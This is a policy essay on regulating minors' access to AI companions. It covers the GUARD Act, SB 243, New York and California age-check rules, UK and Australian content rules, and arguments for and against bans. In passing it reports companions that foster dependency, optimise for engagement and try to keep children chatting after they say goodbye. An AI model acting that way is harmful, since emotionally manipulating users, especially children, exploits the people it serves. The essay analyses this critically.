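Some companies have restricted minors' access without waiting for a law. Character.AI limited how long minors could chat, then closed open-ended chat to them in November 2025. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it developed a new version. Voluntary limits can take effect much faster than legislation, but companies can reverse them more easily.

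The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would prohibit minors from using AI companions and require companies to verify the age of everyone with an account. In August 2026, JCOTS still listed the bill as introduced, and Congress had passed no chatbot law.

A milder bill has advanced further. In June the House of Representatives passed a children's online safety package. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate left its future unclear. Like SB 243, the package includes chatbot rules on disclosures, crisis resources and a break reminder after three hours. A Senate committee later advanced four other proposals, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Another federal bill, the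 SAFE BOTs Act, would stop states from regulating the same matters, so a weak national law could replace stronger state ones.

Britain and Australia have so far focused more on harmful content than on the child's relationship with the companion. Ofcom explained in 2024 that Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users share chatbots they have made, but a private conversation with a company's own companion could fall outside it. The government promised in February 2026 to close that gap for illegal content. Since March 2026, Australia's industry codes have required companion services to protect minors from sexual material and content that encourages self-harm. A companion that keeps a child awake with a harmless story could comply with both countries' content rules.

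### The dispute over age limits

Supporters of a ban can argue that content filters aren't enough. When Sciences Po's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested three products, they found that Replika had strong guardrails but still fostered dependency. A minor's consent does little to justify such a relationship, and parents often can't see it developing. Nobody yet knows how years of AI companionship affect a child, so supporters think companies should have to show that their companions are safe before offering them to children.

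The two organisations don't go quite that far. They want strong age verification, parental oversight, and limits on sexualised and emotionally manipulative conversations with minors. They also want companies to build these protections into the product, because terms of service that exclude children do little if the app lets them in anyway.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues against bans. Ambrose wrote it for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies. Ambrose accepts that children need protection but argues that lawmakers are copying measures that failed on social media. In Ambrose's view, bans cut children off from useful tools, and universal age checks make companies collect more personal data from everyone, including adults.

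Ambrose proposes instead that parents be able to mark a device as a child's. The device would then send a signal to apps and websites, which would have to block age-restricted content. Parents could do this once per device, without uploading anyone's identity documents. Ambrose also favours better parental controls and opposes legal time limits, partly because families differ.

The privacy objection is strong against a law that requires every user to show a passport, but weaker against the newer state laws. New York requires companies to offer at least one way of checking age that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and they must normally delete the data after the check. California lets companies use an age range supplied by the device's operating system, which is close to Ambrose's signal, or skip the age check and give everyone the child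 protections.

However, Ambrose's alternative of blocking age-restricted content does little about engagement optimisation. It wouldn't stop Mira from mentioning the box, because that message contains nothing unsuitable for a child. The objection to time limits is also less persuasive against California's limits, because parents can change them.

Free expression is a more serious problem for bans in the United States. JCOTS notes that courts may have to decide whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech and whether users have a right to receive them. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are protected speech and that minors have free-speech rights. A ban on interactive stories with an AI character could face a similar challenge. A rule that companions must not try to keep users talking after they say goodbye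 should be easier to defend, because it doesn't prohibit any subject.

A ban would also take companions away from children who say they have nobody else to talk to. How much they would lose depends on what the law covers. A 15-year-old who could still ask ChatGPT how to handle a quarrel, but couldn't have an AI girlfriend, would keep some of the support. That distinction is difficult to make, and JCOTS argues that separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for company makes little sense in policy.

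Lying about age weakens every age limit, since a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 gets the adult product. California's option to protect everyone avoids this, but many adults would resent its two-hour daily limit, which would apply to them unless the company actually knew they weren't children.

### Early evidence on effects

There is very little evidence yet on whether these laws help. SB 243 has been in force for 11 months, and companies' first annual reports to the state aren't due until after 1 July 2027. Those reports will give the number of referrals to crisis services and describe safety procedures, so they won't show whether children sleep more or find it easier to stop chatting.

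Character.AI's own ban is also hard to judge. The company still had many users under 18 when it filed for bankruptcy almost a year later, but they could use other parts of the app, so their number doesn't show how many evaded the ban. It also doesn't show whether those who stopped chatting saw more of their friends or moved to another companion.

JCOTS describes the available policies as untested and recommends that Virginia review any law it passes after a year. Washington's and New York's rules begin in January 2027 and California's time limits in July, while many states have no such law. Researchers could use these differences to test the policies by comparing how teenagers' late-night use and sleep change in each group of states, as long as companies don't introduce the same changes across the whole country at once.
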